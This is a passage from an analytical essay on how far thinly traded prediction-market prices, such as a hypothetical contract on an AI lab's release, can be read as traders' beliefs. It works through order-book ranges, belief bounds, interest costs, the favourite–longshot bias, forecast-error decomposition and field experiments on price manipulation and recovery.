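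Even Dubach's figures leave out the thinnest markets. The sample combined the 100 most traded markets with 500 chosen at random from those with at least 100 trades, and 58% of the sample was about cryptocurrencies. The 3-cent half-spread on Kalshi is also skewed toward more heavily traded markets. Bartlett and O'Hara could find usable quotes for only about 7% of trades, and among single-name markets, the median market with quotes had traded 7,108 contracts, compared with 843 for the median market without quotes.

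The spread is also a poor guide to depth. Dubach found that waiting orders on Polymarket are spread over many price levels, so the amount at the best price can be a small part of the total. The total across the whole book is no better a guide. The sample contract in Polymarket's documentation had a midpoint of 8.5 cents and bids for more than 2.1 million contracts at one cent. Those bids add up to about $21,000, but they would not stop the price from falling to two cents.

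The money needed to move the current price to another price of interest is what matters, and it can differ greatly between upward and downward moves. In an example from Kalshi, 5,010 Yes contracts are on sale at 74 cents and there are bids for 75,000 at 71 cents. Buying every Yes contract on sale costs $3,707, while exhausting the bids by buying No at 29 cents costs $21,750.

Contracts with much more money behind them can have the same problem. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports research by the trade publication Risk.net that found patchy trading led to outsize price moves on contracts about financial events.

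### Two ranges to read off the book

The simplest error bar on a market price runs from the bid to the ask, which for Lab X is 24% to 36%. Anyone can look it up, and it covers all four numbers that might appear as the price. But a trader can make the price look more precise with only $4.90. Bidding for five contracts at 29 cents and offering five at 31 narrows the range from twelve points to two.

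The second range takes in every price that one person could reach with a stated sum. For $500 on Lab X, using the orders in the table:

- Upwards: $90 takes everything at 36 cents, $210 everything at 42 and $200 everything at 50, so the last trade is at 50.
- Downwards: $190 uses up the bids at 24 cents, $200 those at 20 and $110 those at 12, so the last trade is at 12.

On the Lab X book, $500 could move the price as low as 12% or as high as 50%, and the two five-contract orders at 29 and 31 would not change that range. Polymarket's page would display these same figures, because it shows the last trade when spreads are this wide. The $500 is a quarter of the contract's total trading volume, and one enthusiast could easily stake it. In the constant-product pool of 700 Yes and 300 No shares, 500 units could move the price as low as 13% or as high as 75%. The range has to be reported with the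 sum, since $100 on the Lab X book could move the price only as low as 24% or as high as 42%.

Neither range has a confidence level, as a 95% interval does. The 12% to 50% range covers the prices one person could briefly set if every waiting order stayed in place and nobody traded back. Other traders may cancel their orders, which would widen the range, or rush to take the other side. At one point, roughly $500 would have pushed a Kalshi contract on colonising Mars by 2050 to 85%, but keeping it there for more than a few hours would probably have cost far more.

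Both ranges also describe only the orders, so they are rough estimates of the price interval, not of the belief or frequency interval. A mistake shared by all twelve Lab X traders would not widen either range.

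## From the price to what traders believe

Even if the Lab X price settles at 30 cents and nobody disputes that number, the twelve traders' average belief could be anywhere from about 10% to about 50%.

### If traders stake their whole budget

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) works out how far a price can differ from traders' average belief. The traders in its model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. Each has a fixed budget unrelated to their belief and is too small to move the price. Such a trader spends the whole budget on whichever side seems underpriced.

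Take ten traders with $100 each and a Yes price of 30 cents:

- Three think the chance is above 30%. They spend $300 on Yes and get 300/0.30 = 1,000 contracts.
- Seven think it is below 30%. They spend $700 on No, at 70 cents, and get 700/0.70 = 1,000 contracts.

Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so this market balances. If four traders thought the chance was above 30%, they would want 1,333 Yes contracts, but the other traders would want only 857 No contracts, and the price would rise. In this model, the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies.

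This fixes how many traders are on each side of 30% but says nothing about how far away they are. The average is lowest if the 70% on the low side are certain there will be no release and the 30% on the high side believe barely more than 30%. It is highest if the low side believe barely less than 30% and the high side are certain of a release:

- Lowest: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 9%.
- Highest: 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 = 51%.

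For any price *p*, the average belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². The price is the midpoint of this interval. The interval is widest at 50 cents, running from 25% to 75%, while at 95 cents it runs from 90% to just under 100%. Manski's example was a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in October 2002, so the traders' average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%.

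Traders may also learn from the price. Manski showed that the price stays the same if they all move their beliefs part of the way towards it, because nobody's belief crosses it. But the range of possible average beliefs shrinks. If all the Lab X traders moved their beliefs halfway to 30%, their revised beliefs would average between 19.5% and 40.5%.

### If traders hold some money back

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski had described the worst case. In their basic model, traders have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of their wealth is worth as much to them as the last. Traders like this bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. Someone with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys *y*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) Yes contracts, or that number of No contracts if the result is negative. With $100 and a price of 30 cents:

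- A trader who believes 40% buys 100 × 0.10/0.21 = 48 Yes contracts for about $14.
- A trader who believes 20% buys 48 No contracts for about $33.

Traders whose beliefs are equally far from the price place orders of equal size, so the market balances when the total gap for beliefs above the price equals the total gap for beliefs below it. This happens when the price equals the average belief, or the wealth-weighted average if some traders are richer. If the traders behind Manski's 9% figure had logarithmic utility, the price would be 9 cents.

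Wolfers and Zitzewitz also simulated traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a 10-point range, the price was usually within a point of the average belief. Bolder traders moved the price towards 50 cents, and more cautious ones moved it towards $0 or $1.

In a free contest on American football games, an average of 1,320 players per game entered probabilities, and exchange prices for the same games stayed close to the players' average. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush stood at 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. Models that fitted both numbers put the average estimate of his chance of winning between 54% and 59%. Both results suggest that a price can be close to traders' average belief, but the contestants and poll respondents were not the people trading.

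The gap between price and average belief grows with disagreement. Under Manski's rule, a crowd that averages 30% would set these prices:

| Beliefs spread evenly from | Price |
|---|---|
| 25% to 35% | 32¢ |
| 20% to 40% | 33¢ |
| 0% to 60% | 37.5¢ |

Traders with logarithmic utility would set a price of 30 cents in all three cases. People do sometimes disagree as much as the traders in the last row. A Michigan survey asked Americans for the chance that a stock fund would gain 10% or more in a year, and the answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that with beliefs that scattered, the simulated price depended heavily on the traders' assumed attitude to risk.

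### Twelve traders

Both models assume that the market has found a balancing price and that no single trader can move it. In the Lab X market, one small order can move the price, and the balancing price could be anywhere between the bid of 24 cents and the ask of 36. Using the bid for Manski's lower bound and the ask for his upper bound gives an average belief between 0.24² = 6% and 2 × 0.36 − 0.36² = 59%.

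Manski's result also assumes that budgets are unrelated to beliefs, and in a market of twelve people one rich trader can violate that assumption. Suppose one trader has $300 and believes the probability is 35%, while the other eleven have $700 between them and all believe it is 5%. A price of 30 cents balances the market, because each side then buys 1,000 contracts. The average belief of the twelve is 7.5%, which is below Manski's lower limit. His formula still holds if beliefs are weighted by money, which gives an average of 14%.

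Logarithmic utility looks doubtful at this scale. It implies that a trader who believes 40% when the price is 30 cents should stake a seventh of their wealth. For someone with $70,000 that is $10,000, five times the total ever traded on Lab X. People who set aside $50 for a prediction site and put it all on one contract behave much more like Manski's traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz themselves advise more caution when trading volume is constrained, beliefs are widely spread or traders have an unusual taste for risk. For a thin AI question, I would therefore start from Manski's wide interval and narrow it only with evidence about the traders.

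Even a perfect estimate of the traders' average belief would leave out people who didn't trade. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), self-selection distorts the price only to the extent that participation is correlated with belief. Suppose half the people who follow Lab X put the probability at 20% and half put it at 40%, for an average of 30%. If the second group is twice as likely to trade, the traders' average is 33%.

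A market run by a formula needs a different calculation. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies traders who trade repeatedly with an automated market maker. If the traders have exponential utility, meaning their appetite for a given bet doesn't depend on their wealth, the price approaches the geometric mean of their beliefs. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to averaging their log-odds. If two equally cautious traders believe the probability is 10% and 50%, the price approaches 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%. Under some other preferences, the order in which people trade can affect the final price. That effect fades in a large crowd, but a market with twelve traders is too small to rely on that.

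### What waiting orders add

The order book holds evidence about beliefs that the price alone leaves out. Someone who bids 24 cents for Yes presumably thinks the chance is at least 24%. Groeger (2016), in *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book*, found an upper limit as well, by considering what the bidder passed up. On Lab X, the bidder could have bought immediately at 36 cents. Suppose a bid at 24 has an even chance of filling, and the bidder believes *q*:

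- Waiting earns 0.5 × (*q* − 24) cents on average.
- Buying immediately earns *q* − 36 cents.
- Waiting is the better choice only if *q* is below 48%.

The bidder therefore believes the probability is between 24% and 48%. By the same reasoning, someone offering to sell at 36 cents believes it is between 12% and 36%. If the Lab X traders divide equally between these two positions, their average belief is between 18% and 42%. This interval is 24 points wide, compared with 42 for Manski's.

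The width of the interval depends on the chance that an order fills. If that chance is one in five, the interval shrinks to between 22.5% and 37.5%, because a trader who expected a large profit would not risk missing the trade. A dozen traders place too few orders for anyone to estimate that chance well.

Groeger had far more data, because the exchange PredictIt gave him every order and trade by the 4,452 traders in its markets on the 2016 Iowa Republican caucus, with an identifier for each trader. Allowing for sampling error, he put the average belief at 41% to 65% for Ted Cruz, 26% to 56% for Donald Trump and 6% to 19% for Marco Rubio. The Cruz contract traded at 45 cents on average, for which Manski's formula gives 20% to 70%. The order data halved the width of that interval, but the narrower one still includes 50%, so it doesn't show whether the average trader expected Cruz, the eventual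 winner, to win. For Rubio, whose contract traded at 7 cents, Manski's interval was already only 13 points wide, and the order data did not give a narrower one.

These estimates leave out "noise traders", who trade without information or a sensible strategy. In Groeger's example, all the informed traders think an event is likely, but the noise traders will sell Yes at any price below 25 cents. Every trade then takes place at 25 cents or less, and an outsider who sees only the prices concludes that the event is unlikely.

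Outsiders can usually see only the current order book. The economist Rajiv Sethi used one to estimate traders' beliefs about whether the Democrats would win the 2012 presidential election, when the best bid was 62.5 cents and the best ask 62.9. He assumed that cautious buyers bid less than they think a contract is worth and cautious sellers ask for more. His estimate of the median belief was 63%, or 65% if he assumed more caution. One of his readers pointed out that the most eager traders' orders fill and disappear, so the orders that remain come from less eager traders.

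In a thin market, people with moderate opinions may never post an order because they expect to gain little. Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, tries to correct for this by assuming that traders' beliefs follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and that a filter hides most of the beliefs near the midpoint. He then looks for the curve and filter that best reproduce the visible orders.

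Hassoun tried the method on 100 snapshots of Polymarket's order book during a basketball playoff game in May 2025. Early in the second quarter, with Boston well ahead of New York, the visible orders implied that traders gave Boston an 82% chance of winning on average, with a standard deviation of 14 points. After the correction, the average was still 82%, but the standard deviation fell to 5 points. The traders may have agreed much more than the visible orders implied.

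There is little evidence yet that the method is reliable. Hassoun tested it on one game, did not formally test the fit and had no independent record of what the traders believed. He also anchors the average belief to the market price, so the method can estimate how much traders disagree but cannot show that their average differs from the price. On Lab X, it would have to fit three parameters to six price levels.

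### Money tied up for years

Traders can agree on a probability and still leave the price far away from it. Suppose everyone thinks an event three years away has a 3% chance, and everyone could earn 4% a year elsewhere:

1. A No contract has a 97% chance of paying $1, so it will be worth 97 cents on average in three years.
2. Money invested at 4% grows by a factor of 1.04³ = 1.125 over that time, so 97 cents then is worth 97/1.125 = 86 cents now.
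3. Nobody will pay more than 86 cents for No, so nobody will push Yes below 14 cents.

These traders also won't pay more than 3/1.125 = 2.7 cents for Yes. They won't trade when the price is between 2.7 and 14 cents, so it can stay wherever the last enthusiastic buyer pushed it.

The same arithmetic shows which beliefs give a trader no reason to act on a price:

| Yes price | Six months left | Three years left |
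|---|---|---|
| 10¢ | 8% to 10% | 0% to 11% |
| 30¢ | 29% to 31% | 21% to 34% |
| 50¢ | 49% to 51% | 44% to 56% |

For Lab X, with six months left, the cost of waiting adds little to the belief interval. But with three years left, that cost could keep a contract at 10 cents even if every trader were certain that the event won't happen.

The two sides also earn different returns for waiting. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains this with a 2012 model by Antweiler. If a contract is worth 20 cents, buying Yes at 18 earns 11% and buying No at 78 earns less than 3%, though both trades make two cents. Fewer people will wait years for the smaller return, so cheap contracts tend to stay overpriced.

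*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* estimates the return that Polymarket traders demanded for waiting, using contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. The estimates range from 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. They may be too high, since some traders may still have had doubts about the outcome. Adjusting prices for these returns removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for near-certain contracts to be more underpriced the longer they had left to run. The adjustment improved the Brier score by less than 1% at every horizon, because most of the error in long-range prices comes from uncertainty about the outcome.

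The 14-cent floor applies to stand-alone questions. On some Polymarket questions with several possible answers, a trader who holds No on many of them can convert most of the position into cash immediately. For example, if the question is which of eight labs will be first to do something within three years, a trader who holds No on seven of them has to wait for only one dollar. At 4% a year, spreading the lost interest on that dollar across seven contracts reduces it from 11 cents per contract to 1.6 cents.

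Exchanges can also pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%. In the three-year example, 4% interest would remove the cost of waiting, and 3.25% would lower the floor from 14 cents to about 5 cents.

Too few long-dated contracts have resolved since then to measure the effect, so Maresca simulated it. In each of 400 markets, ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2 had $10,000 each. Half were told to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. The true chance of the event was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash in a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Maresca varied the time to resolution (four days or two years) and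 whether positions earned interest.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the contract | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final spread | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted an increase of about 6 points. My arithmetic for a 5% event two years away gives a floor of 12 cents, which is also much further from the true probability than the simulated prices were. But the floor is only the price at which selling stops, and the price can settle below it if nobody pays more for Yes.

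Real markets probably perform worse than the simulation suggests. All ten simulated traders had good information and looked at the contract in every round. Maresca also dropped the most cautious traders after a pilot because they rarely took part. On a real question about AI in 2029, such traders may leave, and a single optimist can hold the price near the floor. Interest may help more by keeping people in the market, though it did not significantly narrow the final spread in the simulation.

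### Fees and unlikely outcomes

Fees also keep people from correcting a price. With a fee of one cent per contract, a buyer at 30 cents must think the probability is above 31%, and a seller must think it is below 29%. The fee therefore widens the range of beliefs that lead to no trade by two percentage points.

Cheap contracts are often thought to be overpriced, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8 cents. When they gave each contract equal weight, the loss was 6 cents. When they grouped related contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, buyers gained 4 cents.

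Manski's model can produce this bias, because risk-neutral traders with evenly spread beliefs set prices closer to 50 cents than their average belief. Locked-up money can produce it too. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses even in markets without reported fees, and the losses were no smaller where traders could share collateral across related contracts, so fees and locked-up money cannot be the whole explanation. Buyers may also overestimate long shots, in which case the price reflects their beliefs accurately but the beliefs are wrong.

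The losses look larger in cents per dollar than in percentage points of probability. Across all purchases below 10 cents, the average price was only 0.23 points too high. Someone who pays 5 cents for a contract worth 4 loses a fifth of the stake on average, but the price is off by only one point.

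## How a price with few traders goes wrong and how long it stays wrong

Suppose all twelve Lab X traders bet exactly what they believe. Their price can still miss the true probability, because they know too little, because the platform's formula pulls the price away from their opinions, or because they have not finished trading. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, turned this into an exact sum for markets run by an automated market maker:

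true probability − current price = sampling error + market-maker bias + convergence error

The sum relies on the clearing price, where the traders would stop if they dealt only with each other, and the settled price, where they would stop when trading against the formula. Nobody can observe either price.

- Sampling error is the true probability minus the clearing price.
- Market-maker bias is the clearing price minus the settled price.
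- Convergence error is the settled price minus the current price.

If the true probability is 40%, the clearing price 30%, the settled price 35% and the current price 42%, the three errors are 10, −5 and −7 points. They happen to nearly cancel, adding up to −2, so the current price is only two points too high.

### Too little information

In the model of Dudík and colleagues, each trader has a noisy estimate of the truth. If the estimates are independent and right on average, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of traders, so halving the error takes four times as many traders.

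Suppose the true chance for Lab X is 30%, and each trader's estimate, measured in log-odds, is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of traders would then put the chance somewhere between 14% and 54%. The clearing price in this model is the average of their log-odds, so about two-thirds of the time it would fall in these ranges:

- With 12 traders, 24% to 36%.
- With 1,200 traders, 29% to 31%.

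The error can also be larger with the same twelve traders, because the model weights each trader by appetite for risk. If one of them supplies half the total appetite, the error is as large as it would be with fewer than four equally weighted traders, and the range widens to between 20% and 42%.

Dudík and colleagues leave out mistakes that traders share, which adding more traders does not remove. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the traders' Lab X estimates comes from a belief they all hold, such as trust in the company's announced date. Twelve traders would then give a range of 20% to 43%, and an unlimited number would still give 21% to 41%. New traders reduce the sampling error only if they know something the others don't, so someone who has read the same press release adds money but almost no information. Resampling the twelve traders, a method covered later, cannot detect an error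 they all share.

### What extra depth does

The operator of the market has no control over what the traders know. It does control *b*, the number in the logarithmic formula that sets how much money it takes to move the price, and *b* affects the other two errors in opposite directions. Dudík and colleagues proved two results for small *b*:

- Market-maker bias equals *cb* ± O(*b*²). The constant *c* depends on the formula and the traders' beliefs, and the remainder vanishes faster than *b* does. Doubling a small *b* roughly doubles the bias.
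- Convergence error shrinks with the number of trades *t* as γ^*t*, where γ = 1 − Θ(*b*). This means that γ falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to *b*. Doubling a small *b* roughly halves the number of trades the price needs to settle.

The bias arises because the formula starts from an opening price and traders have to pay to move it. For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds of the settled price are a weighted average of the log-odds of the opening price and of the traders' beliefs. The opening price has weight *b*, and each trader's weight is their appetite for risk. The formula's price therefore approaches the average of the traders' log-odds only when *b* is small compared with their combined appetite for risk.

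The price converges slowly when *b* is small because each trader can move it with a small bet. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% buys a few contracts, the price jumps most of the way to 50%, and they have no reason to buy more. The next trader thinks the chance is 15% and pushes the price down with a similarly small bet. The price keeps jumping between individual opinions until the traders have come back many times and built up substantial positions.

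The table shows this for a version of Lab X that opens at 50% and has twelve traders whose average belief is 30%. Each trader has a risk tolerance of 100 units, so one who puts the probability at 40% would buy about 44 contracts at a fixed price of 30 cents.

| *b* | Settled price | Trades needed to halve the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.1% | about 100 |
| 100 | 31.4% | about 24 |
| 481 | 35.3% | about 17 |

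At *b* = 481, the depth in the earlier pricing example, the price settles fairly quickly, but five points too high. At *b* = 10 it settles almost exactly at the right value, but a market with only 20 trades in total will never get near that price.

Dudík and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated ten traders on a question with five possible answers. A larger *b* gave a smaller combined error after a few trades, and a smaller *b* did so after many trades. They suggest setting *b* in proportion to the total cash that traders are willing to spend. But the operator of a new AI question has to choose *b* before any traders arrive. If only three of the twelve traders turn up and *b* is 481, the price settles at 42%, which reflects the opening price more than Lab X's prospects.

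Order books have no *b* parameter, but a dealer who steadies the price with large standing orders also keeps it closer to their own opinion.

### What 817 random bets left behind

The sum describes where errors come from, but finding out how long they last takes an experiment. The best one is Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment on Manifold, in which they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in one group until the price rose five points, bought No in another until it fell five points, and left the third alone. They made the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, recorded every price hourly for 30 days, and checked once more after 60 days.

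A price that stays high after somebody buys may have been too low before. Because the bets were assigned at random, any lasting difference between the groups must come from the bets themselves. The researchers excluded markets that had fewer than ten traders, were less than a week old or were due to close within 30 days, as well as questions closely related to one already in the sample.

The bets opened a gap of ten points between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. It closed slowly:

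| Time since the bet | Gap between Yes and No groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

A few markets had resolved by day 60, and bets can't affect their final prices. In the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 8.1. A random five-point push therefore left an error of about three points two months later. Each push cost at most $2.

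Other people's careless bets presumably leave similar errors in the price. If four people had each moved a market's price five points on a hunch over the past two months, and each was as likely to buy as to sell, the remaining error would have a standard deviation of about six points, and the price chart would look normal.

Some markets recovered faster than others. Rasooly and Rozzi compared how much of the push had disappeared after a week in different kinds of market:

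| Characteristic | Share undone in markets with more of it | Share undone in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% |

The Metaculus row compares markets that have a matching question on Metaculus with markets that don't. Outside forecasts give traders a reason to think a price is wrong, when they might otherwise take the price itself as evidence. All five differences are in the same direction, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and the one for total volume is the weakest (*p* = 0.19). The researchers could not assign traders at random, so busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

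Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, only 37% of the push to the price had reversed after a week. A contract with twelve traders is near the bottom of the sample by number of traders.

Rasooly and Rozzi could test whether their results depended on play money when Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. They bet on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They moved prices by four points instead of five because a draft of their paper was already circulating, and a run of identical five-point moves might have revealed the experiment. The average bet cost $15.72. Manifold shut the markets down before the experiment finished, leaving six days of complete data.

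The gap between the groups fell from eight points but was still there on every day measured, so real money alone did not remove the errors. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure. The two experiments gave similar results among markets with trading in the past 24 hours, where 43% of the push had disappeared in the dollar markets and 51% in the play-money ones.

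For Lab X, $90 buys everything on offer at 36 cents and raises the ask to 42. Moving a price on Polymarket usually takes more money. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates from past trades how much one-sided buying or selling accompanied a five-point move. The median was $21,773 across all contracts, $8,144 for technology and $5,171 in the least prominent fifth of markets. These medians cover only the 43% of contracts where money moved the price clearly enough to measure, so they leave out many contracts with few trades.

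Even so, large price moves during one-sided trading are common. Across 9,590 markets in 2024 and 2025, Ibrahim and Zaki counted 44,976 moves of at least five points that coincided with unusually heavy buying or selling. They do not treat these as manipulation, because news or well-informed traders can produce the same pattern.

### Why small pushes last longer than large ones

In *Mantic Monday* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes briefly distorting the price in a market on whether Manifold's chief executive, Austin Chen, would be caught up in a scandal. With Chen's permission, Alexander spent 200 units of play money, about $2, at 4:50 one afternoon and moved the price from 4% to 95%. By 5:30 it was back at 4%.

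People often cite this story as evidence that thin markets resist manipulation. But Alexander himself noted that a real attacker might make several small bets and aim to move the price by only a few points. The profit from correcting a price explains why that would work better. Suppose the market used the simple constant-product rule, with a pool small enough for 200 units to take it from 4% to 95%:

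- A trader who believes 4% can push the price back from 95% and expects to make about 183 units, or $1.83.
- In the same pool, a trader who believes 30% can push a price of 35% back down and expects to make 0.3 units, or a third of a cent.

The first trader also nearly doubles their money. The second earns about 4% on the stake and may have to wait months for it.

A small push is also easier to believe. A jump to 95% on a scandal nobody has heard of looks like a mistake or a prank, while a move from 30% to 35% looks like somebody has learned something. Rasooly and Rozzi expect medium-sized pushes to have the greatest lasting effect, since tiny ones do little and huge ones lack credibility. They tested only one size in each experiment, so this remains a conjecture.

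Their model shows how much depends on whether traders learn from the price. Eleven traders have $100 each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, and the traders then take turns adjusting their bets.

- If traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs, about 40% of the push disappears and the rest stays.
- If they adopt the price as their own belief, none of it disappears.
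- If they all start out agreeing on 50%, the price is especially hard to move away from there.

In the first case, part of the push lasts even though nobody has been fooled. The outsider still holds the Yes shares, so the price would return to 50% only if the other traders together held that many more No shares. They dislike risk, so they will take on the extra No shares only if the price stays a little too high. In the twelve-trader market in the table above, the fraction of a push that lasts, measured in log-odds, is *b*/(*b* + 1,200). This is 8% when *b* is 100 and 29% when it is 481, so greater depth makes more of a push permanent, although it also makes the push more expensive.

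Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* by simulating an election market with a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a mistaken view of the odds. The whale shifted the price in proportion to its share of the money in the market, and the shift lasted longer when the other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds. In a market of twelve people, a trader could hold 30% of the money without being rich. If the price equalled the wealth-weighted average of beliefs, one such Lab X trader with a belief 20 points too high would raise it by about six points.

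These results come from models whose traders return to the market repeatedly. On a real thinly traded contract, some of the twelve traders will have placed one bet and never looked at it again.

### Slow reactions to news

A thin price can also go wrong by failing to move when the facts change. Testing this requires an independent estimate of how far each piece of news should move the price, which is hard to get for AI questions and much easier to get in sport. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, used Kalshi contracts on 1,438 professional basketball games. They built a statistical benchmark that estimated a team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and other facts about the game, without using the live market price. They then compared the benchmark with the market price minute by minute.

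When the benchmark moved by ten points, the price moved by about 6.4 points in the same minute. Each ten points of shortfall between the two moves predicted another 2.0 points of movement in the same direction over the next five minutes and 2.4 over fifteen. On these figures, the price had moved by about 7.2 points fifteen minutes after a ten-point move in the benchmark.

Slowness in the market may not explain all of the missing 2.8 points. The benchmark and the live price had the same Brier score, 0.164, so when they disagree it isn't clear which is right. Errors in the benchmark would make the market look less responsive than it was. Angelini and De Angelis tried several other benchmarks, and the price still moved by only 6.4 to 7.0 points for every ten. The drift is better evidence of delay, since a price that already reflected the news would not keep moving predictably in the same direction.

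The shortfall was larger in thinner markets, meaning those with wide spreads, little recent trading and few open contracts. Liquidity made the most difference after striking events such as a change of lead. Prices in busy markets reflected such events more fully than ordinary ones, but this advantage disappeared when liquidity was about two standard deviations below average. Thin markets closed the gap no faster over the following fifteen minutes and, if anything, did so slightly more slowly.

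Traders could see the drift but not profit from it. Trading in the predicted direction gained 0.4 cents per contract at the midpoint but lost 1.2 cents after the cost of the spread, so the error lasted.

The minutes in this study do not carry over to AI questions, since a basketball game ends the same evening and thousands of people are watching. The effect of the spread does carry over, and it is much stronger for Lab X. Suppose news arrives while the waiting orders are still the ones listed earlier, with 250 contracts on sale at 36 cents and 500 at 42:

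- If the news raises the chance to 35%, nobody can profit by buying at 36 cents.
- If it raises the chance to 40%, a buyer can take the 250 contracts at 36 cents and expects to make $10 on a $90 stake.
- If it raises the chance to 50%, the buyer can take both lots and expects to make $75 on $300.

Even in the last case, someone has to notice the news, have $300 to spare and be willing to wait up to six months for the money. The sellers could also cancel their orders first, and Polymarket's page could then keep showing 35%.

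### Automated markets against order books

If thin order books react slowly because there is nobody to trade with, a formula that always quotes a price should help. Robin Hanson made this argument for the logarithmic rule, and Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, using a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to trade with play money on the same 147 questions, in either an order-book market or one run by the logarithmic rule.

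The two attracted similar numbers of traders, with a median of 80 per question in the order book and 74 in the automated market. The automated market had an average Brier score of 0.211, against 0.245 for the order book, a 14% improvement (*p* = 0.024). These scores count both the Yes and No sides, so for a yes-or-no question they are twice as large as under the definition used earlier.

The order book's worst results came on questions with fewer than 100 traders, while on the busiest questions it scored about the same as the automated market. However, the correlation between the number of traders and the difference in scores was weak, at about 0.17. Traders also chose which questions to bet on, so the unpopular questions may have been harder in some other way. The pattern was clearer over time, with the automated market's advantage falling from about 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009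 just before it resolved. This fits the idea that the automated market's pricing formula helps most before many people have traded.

The order book may also have done poorly because Atanasov and colleagues took the last trade before midnight as each market's forecast. In an automated market the last trade is always the current price, but in a thin order book it has the same faults as Lab X's last trade. Using the midpoint between bid and ask might have narrowed the gap, but they did not report one.

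The experiment's thin questions were also much busier than Lab X. A typical question had dozens of traders, all with an incentive to take part. The experiment supports using a formula when there are 50 traders instead of 300, but it provides little evidence about questions with twelve.

The automated market was deep compared with any one trader's money. Moving a price from 50% to 60% cost about $5,500 of the $10,000 in play money that everyone started with. Dudík and colleagues' theory implies that prices in such a market should stay too close to where they opened. A later season of the tournament gives some sign of this. Atanasov and colleagues pushed the prices set by 122 top forecasters in an automated market away from 50% by multiplying their log-odds by 1.32, the figure that had worked best the season before. The Brier score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. The same adjustment would move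 the Lab X market, which settled at 35.3% when its traders believed 30%, to 31%.

Other causes can hold prices too close to 50%. For instance, if each trader has only part of the evidence, their individual estimates will be closer to 50% than the estimate of someone who had all of it, and so will the average of their estimates. The formula may therefore account for only some of the improvement.

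## Whether more money makes prices more accurate

Polymarket's prices seem to be more accurate in markets with more money, but studies that compare similar questions find a much weaker link, and a few find that markets with more money are less accurate. For Polymarket, Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports Brier scores below 0.1 for markets with low liquidity and of 0.016 to 0.026 for markets with more than $1 million in trading, all measured shortly before the outcome.

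### Lopsided questions score well

A low Brier score doesn't require skill when prices are close to 0 or 1, as with the 5% events earlier. Contracts at 10 cents that resolve Yes 10% of the time score 0.09, and contracts at 2 cents that resolve Yes 2% of the time score 0.02. Both sets of prices are perfectly calibrated, and their scores are close to those of Polymarket's small and large markets, respectively. Large markets could therefore score better only because their prices are closer to 0 or 1.

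Platforms often split a question with many possible answers into one contract per answer, which produces a lot of lopsided prices. If a championship has 50 entrants, someone who knows nothing about them can price every contract at 2 cents and get an average Brier score of 0.0196 whoever wins. With ten entrants, the same person would price every contract at 10 cents and score 0.09. The skill score is zero in both cases.

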